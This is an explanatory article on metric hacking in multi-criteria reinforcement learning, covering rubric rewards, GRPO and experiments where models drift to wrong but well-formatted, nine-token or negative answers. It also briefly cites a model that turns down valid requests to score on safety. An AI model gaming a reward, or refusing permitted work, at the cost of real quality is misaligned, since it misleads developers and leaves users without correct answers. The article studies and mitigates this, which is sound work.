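# Metric hacking in multi-criteria training

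## How a model is trained on several criteria at once

Metric hacking is a failure that can occur when a language model is trained on several criteria at once. A developer grades each response on criteria such as correctness, format and length, combines the grades into one number, and trains the model to raise it. In metric hacking, the number goes up but the responses get worse. It is a form of reward hacking, an older term for a system gaining reward without doing what its designers intended.

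Training on several criteria here means reinforcement learning, which usually comes after a model has learned to continue text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The grader may be a short program, a reward model trained on human preferences, or a second language model instructed to judge the responses.

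### From a rubric to a single reward

A single score works well when a program can check the answer. The program compares the final number with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. Many questions have no such check. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a good answer to an open medical or scientific question must be factually correct, complete, relevant, safe and soundly reasoned. A reward model can still give such an answer a single score, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who supplied the comparisons. Even in mathematics, one score leaves things out. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong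 reward carries no information about the reasoning behind an answer. Developers often also want the answer in a fixed format and within a length limit.

A rubric breaks quality into parts. It is a list of criteria, each with a weight, and the grader checks the response against every one. Gunjal and colleagues used two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with a reference answer as the guide. The rubrics average 7.5 items. One of the medical prompts describes a man of 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 to begin with, since overcorrection has risks of its own. In shortened form, the rubric reads:

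| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of the acidity) | 2 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 |

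The list of a response's scores on the criteria is its reward profile. Training needs one number, so an aggregation rule has to turn the profile into a reward. The common choice is the normalised weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. For graded scores, s can take any value between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues reword criteria that describe faults as positive ones for training, such as "avoids misinformation". Mahmoud and colleagues instead keep the negative weight, add its absolute value to the total weight, and give the credit when the fault is absent. The more recent *Rubric Dropout* (2026) still uses the plain weighted sum.

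When scores are added up, points on one criterion can make up for missing points on another. Leaving the fault aside, the weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 22. A response that applies the formula, uses the patient's figures accurately and recommends giving all 780 mEq at once would earn at least 8 points, a reward of 0.36. A one-line response that gives only the safe dose would earn 5 points, a reward of 0.23. The dangerous advice gets the higher reward, even though every criterion is sensible and the grader has marked each one correctly.

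Training on rubrics can still improve a model. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on their rubrics, and it improved both with the weighted sum and when the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10. The single mark did best. Compared with a grader that had no rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation. Weighting the criteria did not help in a smaller experiment on HealthBench, where training with the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, rubrics without importance labels 38.8%, and rubrics cut down to the essential items 34.9%.

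When programs do the scoring, developers often skip the normalisation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as summing all the rewards and passing the total directly to the training algorithm. The rewards can have different scales, as in one of the paper's tasks, where a model learns to call software tools. The format reward there is 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3.

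### How GRPO uses the reward

Most work on this problem uses the training algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

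1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, Gunjal and colleagues groups of 16.
2. The grader scores every response, and the aggregation rule reduces each profile to a reward r.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each response: A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. The update applies that advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative one pushes it down, in proportion to its size.

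Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in a single round, and a separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither depends on which criteria produced the reward.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage in general as the gap between the return from one choice and the policy's average return from the same starting point. GRPO uses the group's average reward for that comparison, so a response with a decent reward still becomes less likely if the group's average is higher. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

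In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, four responses to a mathematics problem each receive 1 or 0 for correctness, format and length, and the reward is the sum of the three scores.

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

The sums have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Response A, the only correct one, falls below the mean, so the update makes it less likely and makes the two wrong but tidy responses more likely. A's advantage is also negative under other versions of the formula. Some implementations divide by the number of responses minus one when they compute the standard deviation, which gives A an advantage of −0.26. Others, as Liu and colleagues note, don't divide by the standard deviation, which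 gives −0.25.

A perfect response, with the profile (1,1,1), would earn 3, more than any of the four. The reward therefore has the right maximum, but training can go wrong before the policy reaches it. In a group with three responses like D, response A has an advantage of +1.73. Its advantage turns negative only after the policy has learned to produce format and brevity without correctness. A larger weight on correctness would help in the original group of four: above 4/3 the advantage of A turns positive, and above 2 it becomes the highest. But no weight helps in a group without a correct response, because every response then scores zero on correctness. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a training run in which the profile (0,1,1) took over in this way, and they trace it to the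 information lost when scores are summed.

### What counts as hacking

The reward that training optimises is a proxy for the quality that the developer has in mind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the risk. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

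J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the invented example, the sum ranks a policy that always answers like B above one that always answers like A, but a user who needs the right answer would rank the policy that answers like A higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. So leaving things out of a reward can be harmless, but not when the omitted things are together worth more than something the proxy rewards.

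That safe case depends on the robot following one of eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no pair of reward functions is safe once a policy may also choose at random. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current state. On that set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies close to the proxy's optimum are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones. The proof uses the fact that average reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other.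 For a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every reward function has a second one that ranks the policies differently and is still safe.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. A language model chooses its words at random, so the result for finite lists offers little reassurance. But it has far fewer weights than there are partial texts it could be continuing, so the policies it can represent don't fill the space in the way the proof requires. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any proxy, but it doesn't prove that a particular training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they call their definition arguably too strict because it counts reversals that training may never encounter.

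A later definition is closer to what experiments can measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Under this definition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In practice, this means comparing the model before and after training.

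Metric hacking occurs when the combined reward, or the score on some of the criteria, rises while the intended quality falls. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) mentions a typical case, in which a model turns down valid requests and its gain on safety offsets its loss on helpfulness. A lower score on one criterion can also be an ordinary trade-off, as when a developer who wants short answers accepts a half-point drop in accuracy to get them. Identifying metric hacking therefore requires a view of what the scores were meant to measure.

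### Four ways in

The simplest cause of metric hacking is a criterion that is easy to meet. Putting an answer in the required format takes little skill, while solving the problem may be beyond the policy for most of the training. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on a much easier objective whatever weights the developer assigns. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the easy criterion need not be flawed, since format and length can both be worth having. In the extreme case, called single-criterion collapse, the policy almost always satisfies one criterion, or a few easy ones, and no longer pursues the others.

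A criterion can also dominate because its scores vary more than the rest. For two criteria, the GRPO advantage works out as

A = (σ₁/σ)z₁ + (σ₂/σ)z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the advantages that each criterion would give by itself, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of its scores within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. A criterion whose scores spread ten times as widely has ten times the pull, even if the developer has given both the same weight. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured the effect in a run with two rewards, where one of them produced updates 10 to 20 times as strong as the other throughout training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes to reweight the rewards by their variance for this reason. Criteria that rise and fall together add to the imbalance. In the four-response example format and length do exactly that, and their joint spread is 1.0 against 0.43 for correctness.

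A criterion can be easy to meet without its scores varying much. Once every response in a group meets an easy criterion, the scores for that criterion are identical and it no longer affects the advantage. By then, though, the policy may produce so few correct responses that training has little correct behavior to reinforce.

Sometimes a grader applies a sound criterion too loosely. For example, a rubric item may ask for an explanation of why the first dose is partial, and a lenient grader may accept a passing mention of caution. Training then reinforces the passing mention. To detect this, Mahmoud and colleagues also grade the same responses on the same rubric with a reference grader, a panel of stronger models that plays no part in training. Any gap between the two rewards therefore comes from the grading.

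The remaining way to hack the metric is to exploit a quality that no criterion covers. If a rubric rewards including facts but has no criterion for false or irrelevant statements, the policy can add both without penalty. A better grader would not fix this, because it would apply the same incomplete rubric.

Each of the cases below isolates one of these four. Outside such experiments, the four are harder to tell apart, and researchers disagree about which one is responsible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models that score higher on their rubrics after training, even though a judge without the rubric prefers the untrained model. It attributes much of this reversal to how the scores are combined, whereas earlier work attributed it to gaps in the rubrics.

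## Mathematics graded on accuracy, format and length

Mathematics makes it easy to follow a policy that settles for easy criteria, because a program can check every score. Yuan and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, with GRPO on 10,000 problems from a public collection. The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, none longer than 3,000 tokens, and a program scored each response on three criteria:

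- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, exactly or as an equivalent expression, and 0 otherwise.
- Format is 1 if the whole response consists of a tagged block of reasoning followed by a tagged answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and falls in a straight line to 0 at 3,000.

Each criterion had a weight of 1, so the reward ranged from 0 to 3. A worked solution of 2,500 tokens earns the full length score, so this score doesn't reward brevity. But a response that reaches the 3,000-token limit loses the length score, and usually the format score too, because it is cut off before the closing tag.

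In the Qwen3 run, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the reward leaves the combined score for format and length, which rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and by step 40 most had the profile (0,1,1), a wrong answer in the right format and within the length limit.

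### Aliasing and lock-in

Yuan and colleagues divide the failure into two stages. In the first, which they call profile aliasing, the sum gives the same reward to responses of quite different kinds. A correct solution without the tags, (1,0,1), and a wrong answer with the tags, (0,1,1), both earn 2. GRPO uses only the sum, so it gives the two the same advantage within a group. Such ties were probably common early in the Qwen3 run. The untrained model answered 56% of the test problems correctly but followed the format in only 26% of its responses, so at least 30% of the responses were correct but wrongly formatted.

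In the second stage, shortcut lock-in, format and length improve faster than accuracy, and wrong answers that meet the format and length criteria displace the correct responses that training could reinforce. With eight responses per problem, and if all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups would contain no correct response at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% at an accuracy of 0.090. Both shares are higher in practice because real problems differ in difficulty.

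Training still strongly reinforces a rare correct response when one appears. In a group with one response scoring (1,1,1) and seven scoring (0,1,1), the correct response has an advantage of +2.65. But after the collapse, the correct responses are likely to be short answers to problems that need little working, and reinforcing them doesn't bring back long solutions to hard problems. Yuan and colleagues describe recovery as difficult, which fits this pattern better than calling it impossible would.

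To track the failure, they count how many responses have the shortcut profile:

shortcut ratio = (number of responses with profile (0,1,1)) / (number of all responses)

The ratio is easy to compute if the developer logs the criteria separately, and it became high under equal weights. However, it also rises on hard problems when the policy takes no shortcut, because a policy that reasons carefully for 2,000 tokens and makes a mistake in the last line has the same (0,1,1) profile. Yuan and colleagues report the ratio together with response length, which is more convincing because genuine attempts at hard problems should not suddenly become short.

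Yuan and colleagues tried giving accuracy a larger fixed weight, 1.5 against 0.75 each for format and length. This breaks the tie described above, because the correct response without tags now earns 2.25 and the wrong one that meets the format and length criteria earns 1.5. Average accuracy on the test problems rose from 37.5% under equal weights to 45.9%, still 10 points below the untrained model. Aliasing therefore can't be the whole explanation. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that a lower weight on the easy criterion delays the collapse without preventing it.

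The training algorithm also made a large difference. With equal weights, Qwen3 reached an average accuracy of 54.3% with Proximal Policy Optimization and 52.5% with the method of Liu and colleagues, which normalises each criterion separately. Slower learning may partly explain the Proximal Policy Optimization result, since the model followed the format in only 53% of responses after training. It explains the other result less well, because the format score there reached 86%. The collapse therefore depends on how GRPO uses the sum as well as on the choice of weights.

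### Why the average score misleads

Yuan and colleagues compared equal weights with three rules that change the weights during training. One is their own Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), and the other two come from *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They tested on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, 83 from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 30 from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives the scores for Qwen3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last four columns are averages over the three tests.

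| Weights | MATH accuracy | AMC accuracy | AIME accuracy | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, inverse rule | 78.0 | 47.3 | 5.3 | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, delta rule | 81.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
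| AMRP | 86.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

With equal weights, the model gave a sixth fewer correct answers on MATH, about two fifths fewer on AMC and three quarters fewer on AIME. One would expect this pattern from a policy that has stopped writing long solutions. The collapse was not total, since the model could still solve most of the easier problems.

The mean of the three criteria ranks equal weights and the two DRBO rules in the same order as accuracy does, but it puts AMRP last instead of first. AMRP is the only rule that left the model more accurate than before, so a developer who chose by the mean would pick a rule that had reduced accuracy. The mean fails as an evaluation for the same reason it fails as a reward: a combined gain of about 107 points on format and length can outweigh a loss of 18 points on accuracy. The mean may also count the same thing twice, because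 after training the format and length averages are within a point of each other under every rule. This suggests that both had come to depend on whether the response ended in time. If so, the mean gave finishing in time twice the weight of accuracy.

The DRBO delta rule beats equal weights on all three criteria, with 13.6 points more accuracy and slightly better format and length. The model trained with equal weights therefore didn't need to lose that accuracy to meet the format and length criteria. Equal-weight training also did badly by its own measure, the sum of the three scores. As in the four-response example, the policy went wrong before it reached the highest reward. AMRP does trade away some format compliance, since fewer than half of its responses on AIME followed the format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need reasoning that often runs into the limit.

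Yuan and colleagues ran each configuration once, but there is some independent support. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with a length score that starts to fall at 1,024 tokens and reaches 0 at 2,048. After GRPO on the summed rewards, the length score rose from 0.419 to 0.973 while correctness fell from 0.327 to 0.296, averaged over three runs. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests dropped from 47.8% to 33.2%. Their GRPO training also included a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. The tight length limit alone can't explain the loss, because a method that lowers a criterion's weight as its average score nears the maximum reached a correctness of 0.533 with a length score of 0.923.

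DeepSeek-Math, the other model in the study by Yuan and colleagues, became more accurate under equal weights. Its average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, with 97.8% of responses in the right format. AMRP raised accuracy to 18.6%, with format and length scores almost as high as under equal weights. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base had no instruction training and solved few problems at first, so learning to finish with a clearly marked answer may have helped it. The high length score under AMRP also suggests that its best solutions fit easily into 2,800 tokens. Qwen3 had more accuracy to lose because many of its solutions were long. Even so, DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on AIME fell from 0.6% to zero under equal weights.

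### Cited answers and open-ended chat

Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison on questions that the model must answer with citations. Each prompt contains a question and three retrieved passages, and the reward weights correctness and citation quality equally. The questions come from ASQA and ELI5. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. ELI5 has open questions that call for an explanation, and a language model judges which of the expected claims follow from the response. To score citation quality, a similar model checks whether the cited passages support the text.

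| Model and weights | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 52.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal | 58.8 | 82.8 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMRP | 63.9 | 89.6 | 23.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 45.8 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, equal | 60.0 | 90.3 | 14.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMRP | 66.1 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 77.0 |

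On ELI5, equal weights raised the citation score and lowered correctness for both models. Llama's correctness score fell by almost a third, while the mean of its two scores rose from 30.3 to 43.3. Yuan and colleagues print one response in which the model cites the relevant passage and fluently describes the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gives the right answer, Rob Davies, although the passages contain it. Citing a passage on the right subject is easier than finding the fact that answers the question.

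On ASQA, however, both scores rose under equal weights, so two criteria of unequal difficulty are not enough to cause hacking. This is probably because the short answers in ASQA often appear in the passages, so a response that follows its sources closely also tends to contain them. Earlier results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that the loss on ELI5 is not inevitable. They trained two older Llama models with equal weights on fluency, correctness and citation quality, using the ReMax algorithm. Correctness on ELI5 barely changed, from 16.7 to 18.3 for one model and from 18.8 to 18.1 for the other, while citation scores rose by 8 and 4 points.

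Open-ended chat showed even less imbalance. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama on about 10,000 prompts, using one reward model, ArmoRM, to score helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For Qwen3, training with equal weights raised the average of the three scores from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP raised it to 79.5. The weights matter little because the scores are highly correlated, so a response that scores higher on one usually scores higher on the others. Chat training may still be vulnerable to metric hacking, because ArmoRM also graded the test responses and would miss the same faults there that it missed in training.

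### Weights that adapt during training

AMRP tries to prevent lock-in by moving weight to whichever criteria are doing badly. After each step in the mathematics runs, it computes a priority U for every criterion i:

Uᵢ = softplus(5(m̄ − mᵢ)) × (1 + sᵢ/mᵢ) × softplus(−5dᵢ)

The new weight is wᵢ = k·Uᵢ / (U₁ + … + Uₖ), where k is the number of criteria, so the weights always average 1. Here m is a running average of the criterion's score, m̄ is the mean of m over all criteria, s is the standard deviation of the score, and d is the change in m since the previous step. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is always positive. It is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.

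The first factor, which Yuan and colleagues call shortfall, is large when a criterion lags behind the others. The second, volatility, is large when its scores vary a lot relative to their average. The third, progress, is large when the criterion has stopped improving or is getting worse. Because the factors are multiplied together, a criterion gets a very high weight only if several of them are large.

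The figures from step 40 illustrate how strong the correction is. Suppose that all scores are 0 or 1, and that accuracy is holding steady at 0.09 and format and length at 0.94 each. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87, and format and length get about 0.06 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length criteria earns 0.13, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.87. Here AMRP nearly switches off the easy criteria until accuracy recovers.

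The two DRBO rules also adapt, but each relies on a single statistic. Chen and colleagues designed them to relieve what they call the bottleneck effect, in which the weakest metric limits the whole model. Apart from a term that favours exploration, their inverse rule makes a weight proportional to 1/(average score + 1). Yuan and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, so the rule can then give one criterion at most twice the weight of another. With the step-40 figures, accuracy would get about 1.8 times the weight of format. This is close to the fixed 2 to 1 ratio that also failed, and the resulting accuracies, 43.5% and 45.9%, are also close.

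The delta rule gives more weight to the criteria that have recently improved the most, which is nearly the opposite of AMRP's progress factor. It kept more of Qwen3's accuracy than the inverse rule did, even though it would be expected to favour format and length early on and make the collapse worse. This may be because format and length stop improving once they are near their maximum and then lose their weight. The delta rule was less reliable elsewhere. It cut DeepSeek-Math's length score from 68.5 to 45.7, and on ELI5 it left both models with worse citations than before training.

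Yuan and colleagues tested each part of AMRP by removing it. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 57.0% without shortfall, 56.3% without volatility and 57.1% without progress. Adding the factors instead of multiplying them gave 57.6%. Most of these losses come from AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points and the model answered copies of the same 30 problems.

Another of their experiments shows how much such results can vary by chance. They repeated the AMRP run with starting weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The rule computes new weights after every step without using the old ones, so the starting weights affect only the first step. Yet the run ended at 57.4%, more than 3 points below the original. The ablations are therefore weak evidence about which of the three factors matters. The 4.8-point gain over the untrained model is also uncertain. Of the 12 settings of the rule's constants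 that Yuan and colleagues tried, the default did best and two ended slightly below the untrained model. But even the worst setting reached 54.5%, 17 points above equal weights. The evidence that AMRP prevents the collapse of Qwen3 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the model.

No adaptive rule of this kind checks whether a reward is valid. AMRP uses only the scores, and a bad grader can produce the same pattern of scores as a neglected skill. If a grader passed one response in twenty at random, its scores would have a low average and a high relative spread, so AMRP would give it a large weight and reinforce noise. Wang and colleagues tested a related fault by setting the length score to zero for about 30% of responses, chosen regardless of length. One adaptive method, which weights criteria by the variance of their scores, lost 10.2 points of correctness, roughly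 all the gain from training. Fixed weights with separate normalisation lost 5.9 points, and two other adaptive methods lost between 2 and 3. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences suggest that the choice of statistic matters a good deal when a grader is faulty.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that errors and biases in the graders can pass through AMRP into the model. Their ELI5 results may contain an example. Under AMRP, Llama's correctness score tripled from 21.7 to 65.3, while Qwen3's rose by little more than a point, and none of the Llama models that Chen and colleagues trained scored above 20 on the same kind of measure. The gain could be real, or the policy could have learned to write text that the grading model accepts as implying the expected claims. The scores can't show which, because the same automatic measure served as both the reward and the test.

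## Correct answers and short answers

Yuan and colleagues recorded the mathematics collapse in one run, and equal weights did no harm in several of their other tests. Li and colleagues looked for conditions under which training is bound to favour the easier criterion. They proved which behaviour GRPO selects in a simplified training problem with two criteria, then compared this prediction with the results of training language models of up to 30 billion parameters.

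### A policy with three actions

Their simplified problem has a single prompt, and a response either meets a criterion or doesn't. The primary criterion, such as correctness, is hard to meet. The secondary one, such as brevity, is easy. The policy writes no text and only picks one of three actions. Chance then decides which criteria the response meets, with these probabilities:

| Action | Both criteria | Primary only | Secondary only | Neither |
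|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Hard | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The parameter η (eta) measures how compatible the two criteria are. At η = 0, no response can meet both, and near η = 1, the same behaviour serves both. The parameter ρ (rho) is the success rate of a serious attempt at the primary criterion, excluding cases where the response meets both criteria.

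Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The hard action then gives a correct answer 91% of the time and the easy action 10% of the time. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the easy action still earns more on average, 1.10 against 1.01. The easy action always gets the point for brevity, whereas the hard action fails on both criteria 9% of the time.

Theorem 1 extends this example to every symmetric aggregation rule, meaning one whose reward stays the same when the two scores are swapped. The rule must also give a higher reward for meeting one criterion than for meeting none, and at least as high a reward for meeting both as for meeting one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the easy action towards 1. This holds for any starting probabilities, any step size and any group of two or more responses.

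To prove this, Li and colleagues compare the easy and the hard action under the same random draw. With probability η, both actions meet both criteria and receive the same reward. Otherwise the easy action meets exactly one criterion, while the hard action meets one with probability ρ and none with probability 1 − ρ. A symmetric rule gives the same reward for either criterion, so the easy action never receives less than the hard one and sometimes receives more. Raising one response's reward while the others in the group stay the same never lowers that response's advantage. The easy action therefore has the higher average advantage, whatever mixture of actions the policy currently produces.

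The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the null action, which has the lowest average advantage, must have a negative one, and the easy action, which has the highest, must have a positive one. The odds of the easy action against the null action keep growing until the null action disappears. With only two actions left, the easy action's advantage is still positive, so the hard action's must be negative, and the hard action disappears too.

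The hard action can stay more likely than the easy one for a long time before this happens, because the size of an update also depends on how often the policy already takes an action. Li and colleagues computed a case with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting from a policy that is 45% hard, 5% easy and 50% null. The hard action becomes more likely at first, and the easy action takes 10,235 updates to reach 99%, or about a million with other values. The calculation also uses the average update and ignores random variation from sampling, so the theorem gives the direction of training in this simplified problem but not the speed of a real run.

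A less visible but more important assumption in the table is that a failed attempt at the primary criterion earns nothing. This holds for brevity, since a long wrong solution meets neither criterion, but not for every easy criterion, since a wrong solution can still have the right format. If failed attempts kept the secondary point, the two actions would earn the same sum on average. If correct solutions always kept it too, the hard action would earn more. Easy criteria are therefore most dangerous when a serious attempt at the primary criterion risks losing the points for them. This fits the run by Yuan and colleagues, where a long solution that reached the token limit usually lost the points for both format and length.

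### When the easy action is the right one

Theorem 1 identifies the winning action, but whether the result counts as hacking depends on what the developer wants. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when the policy with the highest combined reward earns less true reward than some other policy. They check whether this happens under two possible true rewards.

If only the primary criterion matters, the hard action is better by (1 − η)ρ, so the selection is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true reward is a weighted sum with weights w_P for the primary and w_S for the secondary criterion, the hard action is better by

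(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_S)

and the selection is hacking only if ρw_P is greater than w_S. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is a success rate of 1/9. Above it the developer loses by the switch to the easy action. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the true reward is 0.19 for the easy action and 0.83 for the hard one. Below a success rate of 1/9, a quick guess is the better policy, since a serious attempt would cost the point for brevity and rarely produce a correct answer.

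If a developer values the two criteria equally, their sum is the true reward, and the developer has no complaint at any success rate below 1. The proof can't establish what a developer values. That is easy to judge for mathematics problems, where few people want a short wrong answer, and harder for criteria such as safety and helpfulness.

### Nine-token answers

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The primary criterion was a correct final answer. The secondary criterion was a length below 200 tokens in one setting and a negative final answer in the other. The negative-answer criterion represents a fault in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a response can rarely meet both that criterion and the primary one.

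They compared the following ways of using the two scores, among others:

- The sum gives both scores the same weight, and the weighted sum uses 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the secondary criterion.
- The minimum pays 1 only if the response meets both criteria.
- The Lagrangian constraint adds the secondary score to correctness with a weight that changes during training. The weight grows while fewer than half the responses meet the secondary criterion and shrinks once more than half do.
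- Per-criterion normalisation computes a separate advantage for each criterion and adds the advantages.
- Gating pays for the secondary criterion only if the answer is correct.

The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Reward | Short, 1.7B | Short, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
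| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Per-criterion normalisation | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The untrained models are a poor reference because their responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off before the answer. Training on correctness alone shows what the models could learn within that limit, and training on the sum fell far short of that in every column.

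With the summed reward for brevity, both models were averaging nine tokens per response by the end of training. When asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, the smaller model answered only "1". The correct remainder is 4, which the model trained on correctness alone reached in 205 tokens. With the reward for negative answers, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative.

These policies scored well on the reward they were trained on. On Qwen3-4B with the brevity criterion, the policy trained on the sum always gave short answers and was correct 20.7% of the time, for an average of 1.21 points out of 2. Under the same sum, the gated policy would have scored 1.14 and the policy trained on correctness alone 0.70. In the run by Yuan and colleagues, equal weights had produced a policy that was worse even when measured by the sum. Here GRPO found a policy that scores higher on the sum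 than the other two, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

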